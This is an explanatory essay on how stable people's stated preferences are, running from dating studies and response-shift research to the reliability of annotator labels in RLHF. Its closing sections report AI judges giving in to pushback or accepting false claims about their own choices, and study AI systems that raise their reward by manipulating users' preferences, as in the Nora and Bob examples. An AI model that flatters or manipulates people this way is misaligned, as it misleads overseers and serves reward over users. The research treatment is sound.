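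If the adjustment is real, it could be learning or a shift. According to the Ideal Standards Model, the theory behind the study, a partner who falls short of an ideal strains the relationship, and people can ease the strain by lowering the ideal. A partner who exceeds the ideal causes no strain, so people have no reason to raise it. Learning should work in both directions, since Nora could learn how much she likes good looks from a man who was better-looking than she had asked for. If people still lowered their ideals more than they raised them in a matched comparison, that would favour the Ideal Standards Model.

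It would not settle the matter, because people choose whether to stay. Some of those disappointed by their partner's looks will have left because of it within the five months. Many of those who stayed would have found that looks mattered less to them than they had thought, so their ratings would fall because they had learned about their preferences, even if the preferences themselves had not changed.

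### Established couples and a 13-year follow-up

Garth Fletcher, Jeffry Simpson and Geoff Thomas, who helped to develop the Ideal Standards Model, had already reported adjustment in 2000. Gerlach and colleagues describe the daters in that study as changing their expectations to fit their partners more closely. This supports the idea that adjustment continues after a relationship begins. The study can't show how much people had adjusted before it started, because nobody had asked them what they wanted before they met their partners. Couples who match badly are also more likely to separate, so a sample of established couples will match fairly well even if no one in it has adjusted.

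Preferences remain partly stable over longer periods. In the 13-year follow-up by Driebe and colleagues, the average retest correlation of .42 measures how well people kept their position relative to one another on each trait. The researchers also compared each person's whole set of ratings with their own earlier set, and found an average correlation of .73. Much of that agreement exists because most people want similar things. Almost everyone rates kindness above wealth in both surveys, which makes any two sets of answers look alike, even if they come from different people. After the researchers removed this shared pattern, the correlation was .53. Someone who cared unusually strongly about humour in the first survey was therefore fairly likely to do so 13 years later.

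People had much less idea of how they had changed. The changes they perceived correlated at only .20 with the changes in their ratings, and a rough calculation suggests that noise isn't the main reason. In an earlier study, according to Gerlach and colleagues, ratings three weeks apart correlated at .83 on average. If the shortfall from 1 is all noise, the share of the measured 13-year changes that is real is

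(.83 − .42) / (1 − .42) = .71

If people knew exactly how their preferences had changed, their answers would then correlate with the measured changes at about .84, the square root of .71. The actual correlation is so much lower that people must have been largely guessing or relying on a general idea of how tastes change with age. This matters for any study that simply asks people whether a relationship or a rejection has changed what they want.

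In *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits*, Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2024) asked 178 people from the same 13-year project to describe the 322 relationships they had had since the first survey. People's original ideals were related to the traits of their later partners, and their current ideals were related more strongly. The stronger link with current ideals is what we would expect if people adjust their ideals to their partners. But people gave their current ideals and their descriptions of partners in the same survey, and they described former partners from memory, on average more than seven years after the relationship had ended.

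### Stated criteria on speed dates

Speed-dating research seemed to suggest that stated criteria have nothing to do with whom people like, which would make these studies matter less. In Eastwick and Finkel's *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), 163 students said how much they valued physical attractiveness, earning prospects and being personable, both in an ideal partner and in a speed date. They then met 9 to 13 people at a speed-dating event and rated each one.

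Each student rated several people, so the researchers could also measure the student's functional preferences, meaning how steeply their interest rose with a trait. They measured interest by romantic desire, a feeling of chemistry, and whether the student wanted to see the person again.

Eastwick and Finkel tested whether students who said they valued a trait, such as looks, responded more strongly to it, as they should if people know what they want. Of 72 correlations between what students said and how they responded, two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative, about what chance would produce. Yet students' stated preferences were fairly consistent over time. Their answers about earning prospects in an ideal partner before the event correlated at .53 with their answers in the last follow-up survey, about a month later. Their responses were also consistent with one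 another, so a student who desired attractive dates tended to feel chemistry with them too.

Fear of rejection doesn't seem to explain the result. If it did, students' interest should have dropped once a date scored higher than they did. Instead, the higher these dates scored, the more students liked them.

Todd and colleagues had found something similar in 2007. According to *Potentials-Attract or Likes-Attract in Human Mate Choice in China*, 46 people had five-minute conversations at a speed-dating event, and their stated preferences didn't predict whom they chose. The men chose mainly by looks, while the women chose men whose overall desirability matched how attractive the women considered themselves.

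These results are good evidence that stated criteria don't strongly determine whom people like at first, but weaker evidence that the criteria have no effect. With 163 students, Eastwick and Finkel could reliably detect a correlation only if it was about .22 or larger. They also estimated each student's responses from only about a dozen dates, and the resulting noise pulls the correlations towards zero. A few minutes is enough to judge someone's looks but not whether they are reliable or patient. Gerlach and colleagues also point out that only 4 to 7% of speed daters go on to form a relationship with someone they met at the event.

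People can quickly abandon their criteria when a real person seems to be available. *How Do People Feel About Mates?* (Eastwick and Joel, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment in which people chose a favourite from three dating profiles, then learned that this person had at least two of the traits they had called dealbreakers. When the researchers said that the person was in the laboratory and had chosen them too, 74% agreed to a date. These people may have kept their minimum standards for a relationship, since a date is a small commitment and turning someone down is awkward. But a matching service that excluded everyone with a stated dealbreaker would have prevented most of those dates.

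### Stated criteria and later partners

In the Göttingen study, people's first ratings of how important each trait was predicted the traits of the partners they had five months later, except for warmth. People who rated confidence and humour 1 standard deviation higher had partners who were about 0.31 standard deviations higher in confidence and humour. The corresponding difference was 0.26 for status, and for attractiveness it was 0.48 among men and 0.18 among women. Nearly everyone said warmth was very important, so those ratings varied too little to predict much.

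These results rely on participants' own ratings of their partners' traits, and people who value humour may be especially keen to find their new partner funny. To check the ratings, Gerlach and colleagues asked both members of 160 other couples to describe themselves and each other. People's descriptions of themselves correlated with their partners' descriptions of them at about .5 for attractiveness and status, but at only .2 for warmth. People also rated their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. The ratings therefore reflect partners' actual attractiveness and status fairly well, but not their warmth.

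A smaller study by Campbell and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by asking the new partners to describe themselves. According to Driebe and colleagues, it followed 450 single people for five months and recruited 38 of the couples that formed. People's ideals and their partners' self-descriptions correlated at about .15. The sample is tiny, but the correlation is lower than most of the Göttingen figures, as we would expect if some of the match in Göttingen existed only in people's perceptions of their partners.

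People's stated criteria can accurately predict their partners' traits even if they don't choose by those criteria. A law student who wants an ambitious partner, for example, will meet many ambitious people in the law library and could end up with one by choosing at random. To rule this out, researchers would need data on the people participants met but didn't choose, which Gerlach and colleagues didn't have.

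Another way to test criteria is to ask whether people are happier with partners who match them. Eastwick and colleagues did this in their worldwide test and in a separate group of Americans whom they questioned twice, about three and a half months apart. Of these Americans, 189 were single the first time and had a partner the second time, while 709 were with the same partner both times. If people simply revise their ideals to suit their partners, ideals from before a relationship should predict feelings about the partner less well than ideals from during it. The standardized effect of a match was .24 in both groups. The estimate for the 189 people with new partners could easily be off by .1 in either direction, but it gives no sign that revising ideals creates the link between ideals and happiness.

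Another 687 people were single both times. They rated the person they most wanted to be with, and the effect of a match with their earlier ideals was .01. Eastwick and colleagues suggest that rejections in the meantime may have changed these people's ideals. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the Göttingen study people who stayed single changed their ideals less than people who found partners. Eastwick and colleagues also suggest that people see their ideals in someone they are drawn to only if a questionnaire has just reminded them of those ideals. That would explain why single people in the worldwide sample, who answered everything in one sitting, showed an effect of .19, but it would also mean that the questionnaire produced part of that effect.

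### Removing what everyone wants

Estimates of how well criteria predict attraction depend heavily on how researchers measure a match. The obvious method is to correlate a person's ideals with a partner's traits, across all the traits on the list. In the worldwide test, the match measured this way had an effect of .37 on attraction, which fell to .19 after researchers corrected for what people want in general.

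An invented example shows what the correction does.

| | Kind | Attractive | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's ideals | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Average person's ideals | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Daniel's traits | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Average partner's traits | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Nora's ideals and Daniel's traits correlate at .78 because both follow common patterns. Like most people, Nora wants kindness more than religiousness, and like most partners, Daniel is more kind than religious. To find out whether he suits Nora in particular, we subtract people's average ideals from hers and the average partner's traits from his. Nora wants a man who is 1 point more attractive and 1 point less religious than people usually ask for, while Daniel is 1 point less attractive and 1 point more religious than the average partner. The corrected correlation is −1, because Daniel differs from the average partner in the opposite direction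 from what Nora wants.

The uncorrected match also predicts attraction for a reason that has little to do with ideals. Someone who is happy with their partner tends to describe them as kind, funny and loyal. Most people list those traits as ideals, so the partner will seem to match them. In effect, the researcher is using people's happiness to predict their happiness. Eastwick and Joel describe an extreme example, a set of studies in which researchers gave people a deliberately meaningless questionnaire with items such as "The daffodil in my relationship is close to ideal". People with higher scores were more satisfied and committed from week to week, and became more so over time.

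The correction removes most of this problem. In the worldwide test, the effect fell again, to .11, once the analysis also accounted for how well the partner fitted the general pattern. In the companion study by Driebe and colleagues, which covered 322 relationships, a closer match went with more commitment however the researchers measured it, but its link with relationship quality disappeared after the correction.

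Both the larger and the smaller figures are valid. Nora wants a kind man, and she will probably like one more than an unkind one. But a matching service could have predicted that without asking her. Her list is useful to the service only if it improves on what the service would have guessed about anyone, and the smaller, corrected figures measure that improvement. Eastwick and Joel point out that even an effect of .19, from 35 traits together, explains less than 4% of the differences in how people feel about partners.

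For a single trait, the improvement is smaller still. In the worldwide test, people were on average about 0.27 standard deviations more attracted to a partner who was 1 standard deviation higher on a trait. This rose to about 0.31 among people who rated the trait 1 standard deviation more important than others did, and fell to about 0.23 among those who rated it 1 standard deviation less important. Stated importance therefore changed the effect by only about 0.04 in either direction. A study would need about 4,475 people to detect a difference of that size reliably, so it isn't surprising that the speed-dating studies didn't detect one.

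Criteria predicted more when people disagreed about them. The effect was .13 for being religious, which some people want and others avoid, but close to zero for being considerate, which nearly everyone wants. For the criteria on Nora's list, it was .07 for ambition, .06 for education, .04 for humour, .02 for attractiveness and .01 for patience. Patience rose three places between January and June, more than any other criterion on her list, but its stated importance predicts the least about whom she will like.

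## Repeated and reworded questions, in surveys and in AI training data

Before trying to explain why patience rose on Nora's list, the service could check whether her answers are stable enough for the change to need an explanation. It could ask her to rank the same criteria again next week, replace "patient" with "slow to lose his temper", or list the criteria in reverse order. Survey researchers have used checks like these for decades, and AI researchers have begun to apply them to the ratings used to train language models.

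| Check | What a mismatch can reveal | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Noise, or the lack of any opinion | A question that measures the wrong thing both times |
| Reword the question | Answers that depend on the phrasing | A flaw that both wordings share |
| Change the order | Answers that depend on position | Any error unrelated to position |
| Ask several questions about the same value | The lack of a general view | Someone who misreads all of them in the same way |
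| Compare how groups read the question | One word with several meanings | A misreading that every group shares |

Steady answers to a repeated question can reflect something other than the preference being measured. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. If the researchers had asked again with the same layout, people would probably have favored the right again, and their answers would have looked stable. The researchers would have had to change the order to show that position was affecting the answers.

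Changing the order doesn't help when people understand a word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of rating an AI's answer for helpfulness. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own meaning consistently and pass every other check in the table. To detect this, researchers can look for groups whose ratings differ only on that word. If older and younger people give an answer the same marks for accuracy, kindness and practicality, but the older people rate it as more helpful, the two groups probably mean different things by "helpful". Researchers can also ask people how they understood the question.

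A mismatch can also reflect a real change in preferences. If Nora ranks patience higher next week, it may be because she spent an evening with Daniel in between. A shorter gap leaves less time for real change, but she may then remember her first answers and repeat them. A third survey helps distinguish error from change. If Nora and others like her have fixed preferences but answer noisily, their January answers should predict their June answers as well as they predict their March ones. If their preferences are gradually drifting, their January answers should predict the June ones less well than the March ones.

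### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse made this kind of comparison in 1964, using interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if everyone had tossed a coin. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did, which is hard to explain if voters were gradually changing their minds.

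Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. If he was right, only about 30% of people had an opinion on a typical question. They would always agree with themselves, and half of the other 70% would do so by luck, which adds up to 13 in 20. Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

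The model fitted almost perfectly for one rather abstract question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted other questions a little less well, and Converse suspected that a small group had really changed their minds on those.

However, people with weak opinions could produce much the same figures. Suppose each person leans toward one side and reports that leaning 77% of the time. About 65% of people will then take the same side twice, as they would if 30% had firm opinions and the rest had none. With three yes-or-no answers, both accounts also predict that just under half of people will take the same side every time. In this simplified version, three interviews aren't enough to distinguish a weak opinion from no opinion. The difference matters to anyone who combines the answers, because averaging many of them will recover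 a weak leaning only if people have one.

Alternatively, the questions may have been badly written. Converse checked this by picking out people who had raised an issue unprompted. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much steadier, so the wording can't have been the only problem. But people who raise an issue themselves presumably feel strongly about it, so this check doesn't show that everyone else had no view.

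### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also give a steady answer to each of two questions and contradict themselves between them. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the best-known cases, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein discovered, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one study, on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, gamblers considered two bets:

- **The safer bet** had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
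- **The long shot** had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked the gamblers for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the long shot.

Slovic suggests that people setting a price on a bet start from the amount they could win, because both are sums of money, and then adjust too little for the poor odds. When they choose between bets, they give the odds more weight. Repeating either question might not reveal the contradiction, since the same person could choose the safer bet and set a higher price on the long shot every time.

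A similar result was found for road safety programmes. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their numbers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they work out a trade-off. If looks matter most to Nora, she might pick Marcus over Daniel. But if she were asked how patient Daniel would have to be to make up for his looks, she might name a level he already exceeds.

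Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences on the spot, at least for complex and unfamiliar options. He compares them to the umpire in a joke who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Constructed preferences are a problem for models in which people gradually discover fixed tastes, because different questions would seem to uncover different tastes.

The experiments are strong evidence that answers depend on the question, but weaker evidence that people have no underlying preference. Nearly two thirds of the reversals in a later study came from overpricing the long shot. People put a price on it, then took a smaller sum when the researchers offered it instead of the bet. Their prices may have been a poor measure of a preference that their choices measured better, although Slovic points out that the data don't show that choice is the true measure.

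Economists eventually got rid of preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders' final answers were consistent, but this may be because they discovered what they wanted or because they learned to avoid the penalties by sticking to one answer.

### Response shift and the then-test

Health researchers face a related problem when they ask patients about their quality of life before and after an illness or treatment. They call it response shift when the answers change in a way that a change in quality of life doesn't fully explain. The term dates from 1979, when George Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. As Vanier and colleagues recount, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard's team suggested that participants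 were now judging themselves by a different standard.

This is recalibration, as with the patient whose back pain seemed milder after renal colic. Response shift can also involve changed priorities. After a disabling car crash, for example, good relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical fitness. It can also involve a changed meaning, as when someone who has been through depression starts to count exhaustion, which they used to think of as physical, as part of their mental health.

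All three make it harder for a researcher to tell whether a patient's life has improved. Recalibration and changed meaning are also problems for a researcher studying preferences, but changed priorities may be what that researcher wants to measure.

Howard's team proposed what is now called the then-test to deal with recalibration. After treatment, patients rate their current health and then rate their earlier health again. Since they give both ratings at about the same time, they should use the same standard for both. Researchers take the difference between the new and original ratings of their earlier health as a measure of recalibration.

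But patients also have to remember how they were. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) illustrates this with a man who visits his doctor six months after prostate surgery. He rates his current health at 5 out of 10 and his health six months ago at 9. The doctor's file shows that he rated it 3 at the time, when he was in pain and very anxious, but he has since forgotten how anxious he was. The ratings he gave at the time show an improvement of 2 points, while the then-test shows a decline of 4.

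McPhail and Haines therefore added a question about what patients thought they had originally answered. The man in the example says 6, three points above his real answer, and they use that error to correct the then-test:

corrected change = (rating now − then-test rating) + (remembered answer − original answer)

For him, this gives (5 − 9) + (6 − 3) = −1.

They tried the method on 101 older hospital patients, who typically stayed for more than a month. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients rated their health at an average of 63.2 soon after admission and 72.5 when they left, a rise of about 9 points. Looking back, they rated their health on admission at 45.7, which implies a rise of about 27. But they also remembered their original answers as lower than they were, at an average of 47.5. Correcting for this memory error reduced the rise from 27 points to 11, close to the original 9. On another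 score from the same questionnaire, the correction reduced the share of patients for whom the two methods disagreed by a clinically important amount from 83.2% to 7.9%.

McPhail and Haines attribute much of the original disagreement to faulty memory. That doesn't follow from the close match after the correction. If we subtract the ordinary change (rating now − original answer) from the corrected one, all that remains is

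remembered answer − then-test rating

The match therefore shows only that patients gave nearly the same answer to two consecutive questions, one about how their health had been and one about what they had originally said about it. A patient who had recalibrated and forgotten her original answer would probably guess it from how she now saw her earlier health, so recalibration could produce the same match as faulty memory.

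Vanier and colleagues note that people may also work out how they used to feel from how they feel now and how much they expect to have changed. Someone who believes that knee surgery must have helped may recall a worse knee than they had. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used then-tests with 171 people who had a knee ligament reconstructed. One and two years later, the then-tests implied more improvement than the original ratings on almost every measure, by 3 to 18 points out of 100. The researchers treat the difference as recalibration, but acknowledge that no valid method separates it from errors of recall.

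They also report that three quarters of patients shifted by at least 10 points on one or more of six scores. Random noise could produce many of these shifts. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, as they seem to have assumed when planning the study, nearly half of patients would shift that much on any one score without recalibrating or misremembering anything. Noise is a weaker explanation for the average shifts, because it should cancel out across patients.

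The same caution applies to the field as a whole. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies and found that 130 detected response shift. But those studies tested 4,868 possible effects, an average of 32 each, and detected response shift in only 16.3%. If the tests were independent and had a 5% false positive rate, about 80% of studies would find at least one effect even if response shift didn't exist. But the 16.3% rate is over three times what false positives alone would produce, so response shift probably does occur, though the typical recalibration effect was only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

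In a then-test for preferences, Nora would say in June how much looks had mattered to her in January. Her answer would probably be unreliable, given how badly people judged the changes in their own ideals over 13 years.

### Four kinds of response in AI training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of which answer is better. People, usually called annotators, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and then adjust the original model so that it produces answers with high scores. The standard formula links scores to choices:

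probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1.1 points higher, it is 75%.

Developers rarely ask the same annotator to judge the same answer twice, so they usually can't tell a settled preference from a guess. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences before working on better ways to combine them. The researchers looked for repeated judgments in two datasets that used 100-point scales. People rated AI replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

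In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical items where the same annotator had rated both. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all the same. The researchers sorted these 44 into four types by hand.

| Type of response | Example of one annotator's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no preference behind it | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
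| Constructed preference, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference that isn't yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend that developers drop or give less weight to non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix whatever causes artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

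The researchers classified only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so the table doesn't show that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the types also rest on their own judgment. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would produce such different ratings. Recalibration might explain some of the difference. Someone who gives a pleasant greeting 100 early on might give the same greeting 50 after seeing a really useful reply. Researchers can't tell this annotator from one who doesn't care about greetings just by repeating a question.

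PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators' ratings of these differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. The researchers call this a constructed preference, but the annotator may have had firm views about sabotage and misunderstood the version rated 0. That version mentioned maximising the reactor's power output, which someone who knows little about reactors could take for a question about efficiency.

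### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

The researchers then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would use. When they removed the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have given about the same average rating.

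To judge the 18.6%, we would need to know how many verdicts would flip if we removed the same number of annotators at random. Some would, because losing almost any annotator can change a close vote, especially in a small group.

The 13-point gap may also partly come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone whose ratings average 60 can easily differ by 15 points between similar prompts. If ratings tend to be high, harsh annotators will look more consistent even if their views are no firmer. Consistent annotators also aren't necessarily right, and a developer who removes the inconsistent ones might replace a mixture of views with those of stricter people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

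One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that statisticians already have models that allow some annotators or questions to be noisier than others. They reply that a single measure of noise would treat someone with no opinion like someone whose opinion depends on the wording, although the second person's answers still contain information. They accept that if someone prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. I think a richer model could in principle represent the difference, but it would need repeated and reworded questions to learn it, and most datasets don't have them.

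Others argue that the errors average out over many judgments and that RLHF works well enough in practice. Averaging removes random noise, but not errors that most annotators share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that it remains unknown how common such errors are in other datasets and how much they affect finished AI models.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording of the prompt. This is evidence that inattention isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker for greetings, since a careful person may reasonably stop concentrating when a reply says only "Hi there!" The resulting rating is useless to a developer whether that person was bored or had no preference.

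A more practical objection is that every repeated question uses time an annotator could spend on a new one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset. Some people also expect human feedback to matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. That may well happen in mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to check automatically whether an answer was tactful or politically fair.

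### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu tested annotation differently, adapting the card trick from the original choice-blindness studies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, tell them they had chosen it as the better one, and ask them to explain why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged.

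AI models sorted the explanations by which answer they drew on, and Wu reports that the classifications were then checked by hand. In 21% of the swapped trials, people justified their supposed choice with details from the answer they had rejected. One person praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. In 34.5%, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen, and in 35.5% their reasons were too vague to match either.

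These results show that people are only weakly committed to their reports about AI answers, but not that anyone's preference changed. Participants saw two unfamiliar texts and then only one of them, so they may have forgotten which was which. Someone who forgot might still make the same choice if shown both answers again. The people whose reasons fitted their original choice seem to have remembered what they liked about it. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet, since nine who never objected to one described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

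Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences, but bases this claim on earlier experiments with faces and political opinions. People in those experiments chose or rated again after the swap, but Wu's participants didn't.

If human annotators are unreliable, developers could use AI models as judges instead. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 200 pairs of answers. After each model picked an answer and explained why, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials.

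The models' earlier explanations were still in the conversation, so the task didn't require memory. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, with no explanation, four of them accepted the mistake significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always corrected the mistake, so Wu's general conclusion that detection relies on shallow text matching is too strong.

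Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and told the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. These models had a correct record of their choice, so this is a different problem from choice blindness, and developers can't solve it by keeping better records. It arises only when someone argues with the judge.

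In a third experiment, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. The training data contained about 160,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred, and Wu reversed a random share of the labels. The strength of the reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, halved in a small reward model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were. Yet the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

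The formula for RLHF explains why accuracy can stay high even when some labels are wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between their scores. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, A wins (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74% of the time. The gap falls to about 1.0, less than half its original size, but the model still picks A because A still has the higher score.

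A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss much of the corruption. To test whether this matters, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Meanwhile, the corrupted models' own scores kept rising. This is a real danger, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the model that scored the picks had learned from the same data as the others, so people would have to compare the picks to measure it.

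Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost vanished, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu suggests that choice blindness is also most likely for pairs with small score gaps, which would make it especially harmful.

But the swaps in the human experiment came after people had chosen, and a developer would have recorded the original choice. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and it can't be compared with the 16% or 33% that halved the signal. More worrying, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, although people with firm and opposite tastes would also disagree. To find out how many labels are unstable, researchers would have to show the same annotators the same pairs again without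 any swaps, which Wu leaves for future work.

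## AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

Even if developers could remove every error from their preference labels, a system trained to satisfy people could score well either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

Suppose the matching service hands its work to an AI system and scores it on Nora's satisfaction each month. In January, Nora's weights are 3 for attractiveness and 1 for patience, and she is seeing Tom, who scores 7 and 5. He is worth (3 × 7) + (1 × 5) = 26 to her. The system can leave them alone, or it can introduce her to Daniel and spend the first month sending her articles about how patient men make better husbands, which moves her weights to 2 and 2. Daniel is worth 24 to her in the first month and 28 in every later one.

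Over six months, the system scores 6 × 26 = 156 points with Tom and 24 + (5 × 28) = 164 with Daniel. It scores higher by changing Nora's preferences, although six months with Daniel are worth only 144 by her January weights. If the system learns by trial and error, training will favour whatever raised the score, even if nobody designed it to manipulate her.

### A reward function that can change

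In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a general model of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that learns from rewards. It has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads to each state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

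The reward function is ordinarily fixed, but in the new model it depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can therefore score differently depending on θ. A month with Daniel scores 24 under Nora's January preferences and 28 under her preferences after the articles. A policy counts as influencing her if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

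In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would give this a reward of −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step. It therefore gets a higher total reward by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

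A developer who assumes that preferences are fixed still has to collect them at a particular time, and if they change, the timing determines which ones the system serves. Recommender systems trained on clicks use people's preferences at the moment of clicking. In RLHF, people usually judge an answer after reading it, so they can prefer an answer because it flattered or persuaded them. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user wanted at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real training methods match these descriptions only roughly.

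In this example, shortening the system's planning horizon can remove its incentive to steer Nora. Over N months, Tom earns 26N points and Daniel earns 28N − 4, so steering her earns more points only if the system looks more than two months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second state allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that scores each step by current preferences will influence the person once its horizon is long enough.

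But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people distrust later recommendations, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for that distrust. A longer horizon would discourage clickbait but reward slow persuasion, so no horizon prevents both.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a well-aligned system should maximise. Four of them give these results for Nora's six months.

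| How the system judges a plan | Tom | Daniel | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her weights in each month | 156 | 164 | Daniel |
| By her weights at the end | 156 | 168 | Daniel |
| By her January weights | 156 | 144 | Tom |
| By both sets of weights, neither of which may rate the plan below doing nothing | 156 and 144 | 144 and 168 | Tom |

Tom is also the choice under three more definitions. One counts only the next step, where Tom leads by 26 to 24. Another is based on the preferences Nora would have had without the system, and a third allows no departure from them. The eighth uses one privileged set of preferences, such as those she would have if she were free of bias, but someone has to work out what those preferences are.

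If the articles were misleading, judging by current or final weights permits manipulation. Suppose instead that the articles were accurate, and that Nora's true weights had been 2 and 2 all along but she misjudged them in January. Sending the articles is then the most helpful thing the system could do. The table stays the same, though, because in January she judged both men by the weights she thought she had. As a result, the definitions that protected her from manipulation also keep her from learning her true weights.

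Carroll and colleagues find the same ambiguity in Bob's case, where the influence can look desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. In their model, θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it doesn't distinguish someone who has learned something from someone whose tastes have shifted. Privileging one set of preferences could justify allowing the accurate articles and forbidding the misleading ones, but only if somebody already knew Nora's true weights.

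Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that served this ambition would push him into a life he then hates, with a reward of −10 at every step under his new preferences.

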